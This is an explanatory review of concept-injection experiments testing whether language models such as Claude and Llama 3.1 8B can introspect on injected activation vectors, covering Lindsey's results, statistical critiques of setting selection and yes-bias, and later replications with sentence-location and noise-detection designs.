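# Concept injection and introspection in language models: alternative explanations, critiques and replications

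## How a concept injection test works and what it is meant to show

Concept injection tests whether a language model can report on its own internal activity. Researchers find a pattern of activity that represents a concept, add it to the model while the model processes a question, and ask whether it notices anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published such a test in October 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the two best Claude models said they noticed something and named the right concept on about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings, and takes this as evidence of a limited introspective awareness. Other researchers have since repeated the test on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and several think the answers have a simpler explanation.

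Talking to a model cannot establish whether it introspects. Models learn from human writing, including people's descriptions of their own thoughts, so a model can describe its inner life fluently whether or not the description is accurate. Concept injection gives researchers something to check the description against. If a researcher injects the concept "bread" into the model and the conversation never mentions bread, the researcher knows something about the model's internal state that the model could not have learned by reading.

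### Tokens, layers and logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model). At first the vector encodes little more than the token and its position. It then passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer computes something from the vector, partly by fetching information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. The vector that the layers update in this way is called the residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a channel that all the model's components share. The numbers a model computes along the way are its activations. Because the layers add to the stream, an outsider with access to the model can add to it too.

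After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each token it could produce next. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, the software samples a token from them, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

The probability that a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question depends on the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". If "yes" scores d above "no", the odds of yes against no are e^d to 1. A gap of −4 gives "yes" a probability of about 2%, ignoring all other answers, and raising the "yes" logit by 2 increases that to only 12%. If the gap is −1, the same increase takes "yes" from 27% to 73%. An identical disturbance can therefore flip the answers to one question and leave the answers to another almost unchanged, which is why some critics of the test look at logits instead of the answers.

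Training has two broad stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text comes before. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually with sample dialogues first and then with rewards for better answers. Lindsey found that models with the same pretraining but different post-training could behave quite differently in the injection test.

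### Building a vector for "bread"

Lindsey's recipe needs one prompt per word. The researcher gives the model the request "Tell me about bread." and copies out the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the last token before the reply begins. He does the same for 100 other words (desks, gondolas, honey and so on), averages those vectors, and subtracts:

v = h(bread) − average of h over the 100 baseline words

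Subtracting the average largely removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as being a request to talk about something, and leaves roughly what is specific to bread. Suppose the vectors had three entries instead of thousands. If the bread prompt gives (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the average is (1.8, 0.5, −1.0), the concept vector is (0.2, 0, 2.0), and nearly all of the difference is in the third entry.

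Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, write the injection itself as

h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v is the concept vector and α is the injection strength. With α = 2, a stream of (1.0, 1.0, 0.5) becomes (1.4, 1.0, 4.5). Every later layer then computes from the altered numbers, while the text of the conversation stays exactly as it was.

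Injection strengths in different papers are not comparable. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) rescales every vector to length 1 before multiplying it by the strength α, so α is the length of the added vector. Lederman and Mahowald multiply the raw difference by the strength, and the length of that difference can vary with the concept, the layer and the model.

The label "bread" is also somewhat uncertain. Lindsey bases it on the finding that adding the vector at high enough strength makes the model's answers drift towards the word, but he concedes that a vector may also carry other meanings for the model.

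### One injection trial and one control trial

At the start of a standard trial, the experimenter tells the model that he is an interpretability researcher (someone who studies the insides of neural networks), that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that he will do so on half the trials. The model's reply, "Ok," is scripted. The experimenter then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" If the model does, it should say what the thought is about.

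On an injection trial, the experimenters add the bread vector at the line break just before the question and at every later token, including the tokens of the model's answer. The vector is therefore still pushing the model towards bread when it has to name a concept. On a control trial, the model gets the same words without the vector. The correct answer is "yes, bread" on the injection trial and "no" on the control trial.

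A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answers. To pass, an answer must be coherent, claim an injected thought, and name the right concept or a close relative. It must also make the claim before or as it names the concept. In one trial with "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, the model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", stopped, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. This answer fails because by then the model could have inferred the injection from the odd word in its own text. In another trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. That answer also fails, although the vector had plainly affected the output.

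### Three measures with similar names

Papers on concept injection report at least three different success rates, and a reader who mixes them up will find contradictions where there are none. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the cleanest definitions:

| Measure | What counts | On which trials |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The model says that something was injected | Injection trials |
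| False positive | The model says that something was injected | Control trials |
| Forced identification | The model names the right concept after researchers have written the opening "Yes, I detect…" for it | Injection trials |
| Both together | The model claims detection and names the right concept | Injection trials |

The detection rate has to be compared with the false positive rate. A model that answers yes on 40% of injection trials and 40% of control trials has shown no ability to detect injections.

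Lindsey's 20% is the rate at which the model both detects the injection and correctly identifies the concept. Lederman and Mahowald's "correct identification" also requires both, since they grade the concept only in answers that already claim detection. However, they leave incoherent answers out of their detection rates, whereas Lindsey counts them as failures. If 100 injection trials produced 30 garbled answers and 35 claims of detection, the detection rate would be 35% counting all trials and 50% counting only the coherent ones.

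The argument for introspection depends mostly on detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that it is unsurprising for a model to output the word "bread" when a bread direction is added to a late layer. It is harder to explain why the added direction would make the model answer "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected concept, since bread has no obvious connection to the claim that somebody has tampered with the network.

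### What would count as introspection

Three of Lindsey's four criteria for introspection are accuracy, grounding and internality. Accuracy requires what the model says about its internal state to be true. Grounding requires the report to depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate but not grounded, because it is repeating something from its training. Internality requires the state to influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model fails this criterion if it infers from its own strange answers that someone has tricked it past its safety training.

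The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the most demanding. Before reporting a state, the model must form a second internal state that represents the first as such, something like "a thought about love" and not just "love". Lindsey gives the example of a model that is being pushed to say "love" when someone asks what it is thinking about. It begins with the usual opening, "I am thinking about", and the push supplies the last word. The sentence is true and its cause is internal, but the model didn't register anything about its own state before the last word.

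Lindsey does not claim to show this directly, and he calls that an important limitation. His evidence is indirect and depends on the form of the question. An impulse to say "bread" does not answer a question about whether there is an unexpected thought. He argues that a model that says yes with the vector injected and no without it must therefore have registered the impulse in some way.

That inference holds only if the vector cannot lead to a "yes" by another route. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe the general problem that an intervention may change both a model's state and its report without the report depending on the state. They first thought that Lindsey's detection question avoided this problem, because a vector for a concept such as capital letters has nothing to do with being injected. After a reader objected,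 they added a note that the question might not avoid it.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose another, deliberately undemanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. In their example, Google's Gemini estimates its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the next token is chosen. Gemini has no direct access to that setting, but at a low temperature it described its recent responses as consistent and focused, and concluded that its temperature was probably low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

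*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) requires introspection to give a model more reliable information about its own states than an outsider could get by any process that takes no more computation. A man who learns that he has a fever by reading a thermometer can report the fever correctly, but he lacks this privileged access because anyone else in the room could read the thermometer too. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an everyday example of privileged access, since people know that they are hungry without having to watch their own behaviour.

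The temperature example does poorly by this standard. Song and colleagues tested four GPT and Gemini models, which nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

Lindsey prefers this stricter definition to the thin one, and he tries to enforce it with his rule about the order of claim and word. The thin definition is still in use. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) reserve "introspection" for self-reports that are accurate and causally grounded, which is close to Comșa and Shanahan's position. Researchers who agree on every measurement can therefore still disagree about whether a model "introspects".

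Concept injection plausibly meets the demand for privileged access, because the vector never appears in the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) criticizes Lindsey's conclusion but grants that the test meets this demand by design. It disputes the further step from privileged access to a representation of the model's own states. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* objects more fundamentally to the thin account, arguing that language models lack a persisting subject whose states the reports could be about. No injection result could settle whether they have one.

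### Simpler explanations and how to test them

Four explanations compete with introspection. They can also work together, for instance when one produces the "yes" and another the word "bread".

- Yes-bias: injection pushes the model towards "yes" whatever the question. The check is to inject the same vectors while asking something whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Introspection predicts a larger shift on the detection question, and yes-bias predicts the same shift on both. *Introspection or entropy* proposes a variant in which injection wears down whatever confidence the model had. In that case, questions that normally get a confident "yes" should drift towards "no".

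- An urge to mention the concept: the vector inclines the model to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread is an easy way to do so. This was the objection to Morris and Plunkett, and it came with a story. A playwright has bet $1,000 that he can work "aardvark" into a play, and the play has a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks what he notices. The patient will say yes, he sees an aardvark, and the playwright has detected nothing. If models do the same, claims of detection should become rarer once the prompt offers another way to bring up the concept, such as an invitation to discuss any topic if there is no injected thought.

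- General anomaly detection: the model registers that something is unusual, without registering that the cause was a change to its activations. Singh and colleagues test this with a third kind of trial, in which the wording of the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept. A model that recognises injections as such should say that nobody injected anything, while an anomaly detector should raise the alarm anyway. (Whether anomaly detection is itself a modest kind of introspection is a separate dispute.)

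- Selection of favourable settings: researchers try many layers and strengths, and the best of many noisy results looks better than it really is. Suppose the true success rate were 5% at each of 40 settings, with 50 trials per setting. The best setting would typically show about 12% by luck alone. The remedy is to fix the layer and strength first and then test on new concepts, where an inflated rate should fall back. Selection can exaggerate a small effect, but it cannot turn a true rate of zero into successes.

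## The original Claude result: its size, its selection and its own controls

Lindsey ran the injected-thought test on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. For each model he tried four injection strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8) at layers spread roughly evenly through the network, with 50 trials at every combination of layer and strength. The concepts came from a list of 50 random words, including dust, xylophones, secrecy, denim and milk. He injected each vector into the same layer he had taken it from.

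Opus 4.1 did best when Lindsey injected the concept about two thirds of the way through its layers, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. With those settings, it detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials, or roughly ten in 50. Opus 4 did about as well. In 100 control trials with no injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect a thought.

Most injection trials failed, in different ways. At low strengths the model usually reported nothing. At high strengths the concept dominated its responses. With "vegetables" injected, for example, the model remarked that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Lindsey also found that the model missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others, so weak injections cannot account for all the failures.

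The grading was lenient in one respect. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was instructed to accept "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the injected word as an answer. A model that only had an urge to say "bread" could easily produce that sentence. Other successes are less open to this explanation. With "constellations" injected, Opus 4.1 said it detected an injected thought before naming the concept.

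### The hand-picked examples

The best-known example from the paper comes from outside its set of 50 random words. Lindsey took the model's activations for a prompt in capital letters, subtracted those for a control prompt, and injected the difference. Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. Similar examples involve vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation".

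He calls these examples, none of which count towards the 20%, "intentionally cherry-picked", meaning that he chose the prompts and the injection strengths. He did not choose among several answers, because he generated them at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next token. He adds that such examples were not very hard to find, since the model seemed best at noticing abstract concepts, especially ones with some emotional charge.

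The paper's examples give a misleading picture of the typical trial and of how much a successful answer establishes. In the all-capitals example, the model also described the thought as overly intense, and in the "shutdown" and "appreciation" examples it described emotional reactions. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up these details, probably influenced in part by the wording of the prompt. His experiment can check the model's claims that something was injected and what it was, but not the rest of its answer.

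### How much can selection explain?

With only 50 trials, the 10 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%, even before adjusting for the choice of the best setting. Zero false positives in 100 trials is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

Suppose that injection does nothing at all. The model claims an injected thought on 3% of trials regardless, and by sheer luck it names the right concept every time it does. (This is absurdly generous. Some of the helpful-only models, which Anthropic trains not to refuse requests, did raise false alarms, and they named apples, elephants, umbrellas and carousels.) The chance of ten or more successes in 50 trials at one setting is then

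P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.03^k × 0.97^(50−k), summed from k = 10 to 50, ≈ 0.000002

or about two in a million.

Lindsey tried many settings, though, and his text does not give the number of layers. A reasonable guess is 25, since *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that he supervised, uses 25 evenly spaced layers. With four strengths, that would make 100 settings per model. The chance that at least one of them reaches ten successes is at most 100 times two in a million, or 1 in 5,000. Counting the settings of all nine models raises this upper limit to about 1 in 550. Both limits hold even if neighbouring layers give similar results. With a true rate of 3% everywhere, the best of 100 settings would typically show five successes, or 10%.

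Selection probably inflated the result but did not create it. If six settings around the peak all had a true success rate of 14%, the best of them would typically show ten successes in 50, or 20%. A true rate of 14% is therefore about as plausible as one of 20%.

Two other findings suggest that the peak is not due to chance. In a separate experiment, Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. Opus 4.1 did best at the same layer as before. He also tested five more lists of 50 items at that layer and a fixed strength of 2: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. The model had some successes on every list and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". A handful of these words had been on the original list, but most were new, so this test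 comes close to the proper remedy for selection.

This arithmetic cannot rule out a bias caused by the injection itself, because the false positive rate comes from trials without injection. Suppose adding any concept vector made the model answer "yes" to the detection question one time in five, without the model detecting the injection. Ten successes in 50 would then be the expected result at a single setting, since the active vector would also supply the right word. The control trials would still show zero false positives. A control for this bias has to keep the injection and change something else.

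### Unrelated yes-or-no questions

Lindsey's main control for a general bias toward "yes" used 20 questions whose correct answer is no. Ten were factual, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. The other ten were about the model, such as whether it gets tired or can make phone calls. He injected the same concept vectors while Opus 4.1 answered, and "yes" answers did not become more common. The vectors did affect the answers, which mentioned the injected concepts more often as the strength increased. The answers became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2.

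This rules out a bias strong enough to overturn a firm "no". It would miss a weaker one, because Claude is presumably very sure that people cannot breathe underwater. As a hypothetical example, suppose that "yes" scores 10 logits below "no" on that question and 5 below on the detection question. Without an injection, the model would almost never say "yes" to either. If the injection raised "yes" by 4 logits on both, the model would say "yes" to the underwater question only 0.2% of the time, but to the detection question 27% of the time. *Introspection or entropy* reports that injection does raise the "yes" logit on unrelated questions in open models.

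The ten questions about the model match the detection question better than the factual ones do, but training has probably made Claude quite sure that it isn't human and doesn't get tired. A closer control would have used questions on which the model leans towards "no" about as strongly as it does on the detection question.

### The urge to mention the concept

On this explanation, the model says "yes" only because that lets it go on to say "bread". Lindsey's rule that the claim must not come after the word doesn't exclude this explanation, because a model planning to say "bread" would also make the claim first.

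Lindsey tested this explanation by changing the end of the prompt. He still asked the model to describe the injected thought if it detected one, but added, "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice." If the injection only makes the model more likely to talk about bread, the model can now give its default answer, no, and choose bread as its concept, so claims of detection should become much rarer. The detection rate was 18% (nine of 50 trials), and the answers were much like those in the original experiment.

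This is good evidence that the urge is not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that it plays no part. True rates of 25% with the original wording and 13% with the new one would be consistent with the two results, so the new wording could have halved the effect without the experiment detecting it. Lindsey does not report how often the model denied an injection and then chose the injected concept as its topic, which would have been a direct measure of the urge's strength.

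Some of the failures in the original experiment suggest the same thing as the new prompt, that injection can push the model to mention a concept without making it answer "yes". In one of them, the model denied detecting any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

With two simpler prompts, "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?", Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept much more often than the other models did. But a model can be expected to name something in response to these prompts whether or not it has noticed anything, and Lindsey accepts that the urge to say the concept could explain the results.

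### Random and negated vectors

Lindsey injected random vectors, which have no known meaning, to test whether any disturbance would make the model report an injection. They had no effect until scaled to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength that worked well for real concepts. Even then, Opus 4.1 reported an injection on only 9 of 100 trials. A random vector has no correct concept to name, so these nine successes required only detection. The 20% success rate for real concepts also required naming the concept correctly.

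The random-vector result counts against the explanation that the model reports an injection whenever its activations are far from normal. It is weaker evidence on whether injection simply biases the model towards answering "yes". Most of a random vector probably lies in directions that the later layers hardly use, so it should have less effect than a concept vector on everything the model does, including any bias towards "yes".

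Negated vectors are more informative. To negate the bread vector, the researcher subtracts it from the residual stream instead of adding it. The result is not the opposite of bread in any obvious sense. Lindsey found that, at strength 4, negated vectors were about as effective as ordinary ones at making the model report an injection.

The model still claimed to detect a concept when the concept vector was subtracted, which makes one simple form of yes-bias unlikely. If the vectors happened to contain a component that directly raises the "yes" logit, subtracting them should lower that logit and the claims of detection should disappear. Since they did not, the model seems to respond to a disturbance in either direction. An anomaly detector would do that, but so would a general loss of confidence, so the result does not rule out a yes-bias caused by lost confidence.

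The words that Opus 4.1 claimed to notice on these trials, including "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", had no clear pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up the content but thinks it may really have noticed the injection. Lederman and Mahowald later argued for a similar distinction in open-weight models between noticing an injection and naming its content.

### "Are you experiencing anything unusual?"

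The standard prompt explains injected thoughts to the model, which may lead it to expect one. Lindsey therefore also asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", at the best layer and strength 2. Opus 4.1 said yes on 20% of trials without an injection and on 42% with one. Only two of the 50 answers suggested introspection. With "amphitheaters" injected, the model described concert halls made of cognitive structure, and with "memories" it described different textures of remembering.

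He concludes that the explanation in the standard prompt helps the model, and that some of the ability may remain without it. But while injection added about eleven "yes" answers in 50 trials, at most two of all the "yes" answers showed any sign of the concept. In the rest, the model could have noticed something without knowing what it was, or the answers could reflect yes-bias. That bias would show up more easily here than on the 20 unrelated questions, because the model's default "no" is much less firm here.

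The size of the increase gives a rough idea of how much such a bias could explain. Going from 20% to 42% means raising "yes" by about 1.1 logits relative to "no". The same increase on the detection question would raise a false positive rate of 3% to about 8%, well short of the 20% detection rate. So the central estimate favours Lindsey, even if every additional "yes" came from bias. But with only 50 trials in each condition, the true increase could be nearly 2 logits, which would raise 3% to about 18%. Reaching 18% requires the highest plausible values for both the increase and the false positive rate, and it assumes that the bias is the same for both questions. A uniform bias looks unlikely to explain the whole result, but the paper's data don't quite exclude it.

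### Base and helpful-only models

Lindsey also tested base models and the helpful-only variants, scoring each by its rate of correct identification minus its false positive rate. No base model scored above zero, and the base models generally had fairly high false positive rates. Some helpful-only models also had many false positives, but the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 scored significantly above zero.

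He infers that post-training is key to bringing out strong introspective awareness. The comparison makes it less likely that a concept vector automatically produces a correct "yes, bread" in any large language model. But the score gives no credit for detecting an injection if the model then names the wrong concept. A base model that said "yes" on 60% of injection trials, named the right concept on 25%, and said "yes" on 30% of control trials would score −5 points, even though it said "yes" twice as often when a concept was injected.

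Post-training may also give models a strong tendency to say no, which would be enough to bring false positives down to zero. The released models' lack of false positives on control trials may therefore reflect this caution as much as an ability to tell control trials from injection trials.

### An experiment with a better control

Another injection experiment in the paper controls for yes-bias much more convincingly. Lindsey shows the model a sentence and asks what word comes to mind, but writes the model's answer himself, for example "bread" after an unrelated sentence. He then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Models typically call it an accident. If he injects the "bread" vector while the model reads the original sentence, Opus 4.1 more often says that it meant to say "bread", and it may invent a reason.

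The matching vector made the model disown the answer less often than a vector for an unrelated word did. Injecting the bread vector later, during the question about the accident, had no similar effect. A general push towards "yes" should occur whichever concept Lindsey injects, so it does not explain why the matching word matters. The detection test has no equivalent comparison, because "yes" is the correct answer there for every injected concept.

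The experiment suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether a word was its own. It doesn't show that the model can recognise tampering, which is a different ability. The tampering works by causing the model to misjudge whether the word was its own. It also worked best at a different layer, slightly more than halfway through the model, which Lindsey takes as a sign that separate mechanisms are involved.

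### Lindsey's own minimal explanation

Lindsey suggests that the model's "yes" may come from an anomaly detector, some part of the network that responds when activations differ from what they would normally be in the current context. He does not think the detection result requires a general ability to inspect thoughts.

Normal activations depend on the prompt, so the detector cannot be quite as simple as one neuron for each direction in which activations might deviate from a fixed value. It may also be sensitive only to some directions, since Opus 4.1 notices some concepts more easily than others. Models don't encounter concept injection in training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose, which Lindsey leaves open.

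He considers this explanation compatible with introspective awareness. By his definition, the model need not represent the whole thought before reporting it, and it can be enough to register that the thought was unusual in context. A critic who requires the model to know what the thought was, or where it came from, will see the same detector as an alternative to introspection. His evidence for the detector is indirect. He did not look for the relevant neurons in this study, and he says the study does not establish any particular mechanism.

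The limitations he lists mostly concern how far the result generalises. He used only one or a few prompts for each experiment and expects the results to depend on them, possibly a great deal. Injection creates a situation that never arises in ordinary use. Claude models differ in many ways, so he cannot say why some do better. He also stresses that the ability is unreliable and that the models still fail most of the time.

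### Later Claude models

The 20% figure is for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in 2025. Lindsey ran the experiments before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, and the company has since released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, among others. He suggests that introspection may improve as models become more capable, because the two Opus models were the most capable he tested and the best at the task. But he found no strong relation between capability and success among the other models, so the trend rests largely on two closely related models and is not a sound basis for predicting how a later model would do.

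In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used a version of the injected-thought prompt on Sonnet 4.5. They began the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected an injected thought, then looked at which word came next. Without an injection, the most likely word was "elephant". This was also one of the two most common false alarms from the helpful-only version of Opus 4, which may be a coincidence. When they injected a concept while the model read the question, it named that concept in most trials. This rate is not comparable to the 20%, because the model no longer had to decide whether there was anything to detect.

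Gurnee and colleagues injected directions that, on average over many texts, make the model more likely to say a particular word at that point or later. When they injected a "lightning" direction during the question, the model named lightning as the thought but did not say "lightning" earlier in its answer. So an injected concept can be available for the model to report without constantly pushing it to say the word.

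They also took concept vectors made by Lindsey's recipe and isolated the part that consists of such word directions. This part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical vector, yet it produced correct reports almost as often as the pure word directions did. The remaining 93% or so produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. Most of such a vector therefore contributes little to naming the concept. The experiment cannot show whether it contributes to the "yes", because the "yes" was already written.

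## Llama 3.1 8B: yes-bias, and asking where the injection was instead

Lindsey's control for yes-bias counted answers, so it could have missed a weak push towards "yes". Researchers can look for such a push in the logits of an open-weight model, and a group at Harvard did so with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The first version of their paper, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025), seemed to confirm Lindsey's finding, reporting that Llama passed his test 20% of the time, as Claude had. *Detecting the Disturbance*, a heavily revised version with two more authors, concluded that yes-or-no detection in this model is an artefact.

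### The 20% that matched Claude's

The first version used ten concepts, half of them ordinary nouns such as "dust" and half more abstract, such as "betrayal". Hahami and colleagues injected each one at four layers and three strengths, with two kinds of vector and two choices of which tokens to inject, for a total of 480 trials. The 20% came from the best combination, layer 15 at strength 9.

The match with Claude is a coincidence. Each combination of layer, strength and vector type covered at most 20 trials, so 20% means at most four successes. Over all 480 trials, the success rate was 3.3%. If every combination had that same underlying rate, the best of the 24 would typically have reached 10% or 15% by luck. Every trial also contained an injection, so there is no false positive rate to compare with the success rate.

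Performance seemed to collapse when the wording changed. At the best setting, the model picked the injected concept correctly 18% of the time from ten options and 56% of the time from two. Averaged over all settings, it scored 2.3% with ten options and 24% with two, too far below the 10% and 50% expected from blind guessing for ignorance alone to explain. The grading probably caused these low averages, because the prompt demanded a single letter and a judge model then failed any answer that did not coherently describe a mental state.

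The main positive result of this version has a worse problem. The prompt told the model that strengths of 1 to 5 count as weak, 5 to 10 as moderate, 10 to 15 as strong and anything higher as very strong. The model then classified injections with up to 70% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. But the trials behind the 70% figure all had a strength of 9, so always answering "moderate" would have scored 100%. Accuracy across all strengths was 18%. The revised version, described below, has a much better test of sensitivity to strength.

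### The same shift on questions about the Moon

For the revised version, Hahami and colleagues asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought, and measured how far the injection raised "yes" relative to "no". They then made identical injections while asking questions with an obvious negative answer, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. They did this at eight layers and five strengths, 40 settings in all, and computed

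net signal = shift on the detection question − shift on the control questions

If the model noticed injections, the net signal should be clearly positive. It averaged −0.01 logits, with a spread of 0.03, while the shifts themselves reached about 3.2 logits. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across the 40 settings. The injection pushed the model towards "yes" by nearly the same amount whether the question was about its own activations or about cheese.

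Without an injection, "yes" scored 3.96 logits below "no" on the detection question, a probability of about 2%. A shift of 3.2 logits raises that to about 32%, so the model still answered "no". But if any rise in "yes" above its usual level counts as detection, the model appears to detect injections very well, scoring 97.3% at its best setting (layer 0, strength 5).

This is an example of the gap in Lindsey's control. A push of 3 logits is large, but counting Llama's most probable answers to the Moon question would have shown no change. This does not show that Claude's successes were also bias, because Claude did answer "yes" to the detection question and named the right concept when it did.

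The same group returned to the control in July 2026 in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026). They attribute the whole rise in "yes" on Llama 3.1 8B to bias and call yes-or-no detection fundamentally confounded in small models, though they say larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may not have the problem. In an appendix, however, they conclude from the same figures that the model's "yes" reflects real sensitivity, because they treat −0.006 as the shift on the control question alone. In the main text, −0.006 is the difference between the shifts on the detection and control questions, and the plotted points lie on the line where the two are equal. The appendix looks like a mistake, particularly since *Introspection or entropy* found a shift on unrelated questions in fourteen open models.

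### Asking which sentence

A test that doesn't ask for a "yes" or "no" avoids the yes-bias. Godet, a physicist at CNRS in Paris, proposed one in December 2025. The experimenter injects a vector into one sentence of a list and asks the model which sentence it was. Hahami and colleagues adopted this design for Llama. In each trial, they draw ten short sentences from a bank of 100 and inject the vector only into the tokens of one. They tell the model that one sentence has an injected thought and end the prompt with an unfinished answer, "The sentence with the injected thought is SENTENCE", so that the next token has to be a number. They take the number with the highest logit as the model's choice.

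The arithmetic of the choice removes yes-bias. The probability of answer i, among the ten numbers, is

P(i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit for number i. Raising the logit for "yes" does nothing here, because "yes" is not one of the options. If the injection raises all ten numbers by the same amount c, the factor e^c appears above and below the line and cancels. A fixed liking for one number doesn't help either. The experimenters keep the same ten sentences and move the injection through all ten positions, so a model that always answers "3" is right exactly once in ten.

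Llama located the injection with up to 88% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. In a second test, the experimenters injected two sentences at different strengths, for example 7 and 3, and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. Llama scored 83%, against a chance level of 50%, which is also what a model would score if it always picked the first sentence.

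The information about the injection therefore does affect the model's answers, even though the yes-or-no question showed no trace of it. Godet suggests that the obstacle may be verbalization, with the model able to introspect but unwilling to admit it. That explanation fits Llama badly, because a reluctant model would still show a larger rise in the "yes" logit on the detection question than on the Moon question, even if the rise were too small to change the answer. Hahami and colleagues found no such difference. It seems more likely that the model uses information when comparing sentences that it doesn't use when answering the yes-or-no question.

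### Why early layers work best

Both successes depend on injecting the vector in early layers. When Hahami and colleagues injected it later, accuracy fell to chance. Lindsey, by contrast, got his best results when injecting about two thirds of the way through Claude.

The two tests put the vector in different places, which may be enough to explain the difference. Lindsey's vector is still active while the model answers. In the sentence test, the vector acts on a few tokens in the middle of the prompt, and the answer comes from the last token. Its effect can reach the last token only through attention, which lets a layer use information from earlier tokens. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) checked this on another model in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. When they blocked attention to the injected tokens in all later layers, the disturbance disappeared entirely from the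 rest of the text. Injecting at a late layer leaves few layers in which attention can pick up the vector.

The result is also less impressive because it comes from early layers. Rubin and colleagues found that the typical length of Llama's residual stream at layer 2 is about 2.5. The 88% came from adding a vector of length 5 at that layer, about twice the length of the stream itself. The stream still encodes mainly the words themselves at that depth, so the later layers may receive something much like a sentence with the wrong words in it. A model could pick out such a sentence without detecting that someone had changed its activations rather than its text.

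A vector that large might also draw attention to the altered sentence whatever the question is. The model would then answer "4" because sentence 4 stands out, and it would do the same if asked which sentence mentioned a dog. Hahami and colleagues' design doesn't rule this out, but a study of random noise does.

### Noise in place of concepts

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used random noise instead of concept vectors. Random noise has no topic, so it doesn't push the model to mention a particular concept. They applied two kinds of noise at every layer to the tokens of one sentence. Dropout sets each number in a vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p), which keeps the average unchanged. Some developers use it in training to make networks more robust. Gaussian noise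 adds a random amount to each number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

Eight open-weight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, were shown two sentences labelled A and B and asked which one had been perturbed with noise. Chance is 50%. Once the noise was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

As a control for the sentence test, Fornasiere and colleagues again perturbed one of two sentences, but asked an easy question about their content, such as which was about animals. The perturbed sentence was the correct answer in half the trials, so a model that chose it whatever the question would score 100% on the first task and 50% on this one. Every model had a range of noise strengths at which it could locate the noise and still answer at least 95% of the content questions correctly. So the models' answers depended on the question,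 not just on which sentence stood out.

Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether the models were choosing the sentence that the noise had made less probable. They compared the probability each model assigned to the words with and without noise. For most models, the perturbed sentence was not less probable, and it was often more probable. They speculate that the models track how far a sentence's activations lie from the normal range, but leave the question open. Perturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than perturbing all of them, which agrees with the pattern in Llama.

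They also asked the models the yes-or-no question about a single sentence, with no other sentence for comparison. The options were lettered A and B in random order, so a push towards the word "yes" would have helped less than in Hahami and colleagues' test. Without a perturbation, no model claimed one on more than 12.6% of trials. At the highest strengths, most models claimed one on at least 66% of trials with dropout and at least 95.9% with Gaussian noise. When the models were asked other questions about the same sentence for which the correct answer was no, such as whether it was in French, none said "yes" more than 17.1% of the time.

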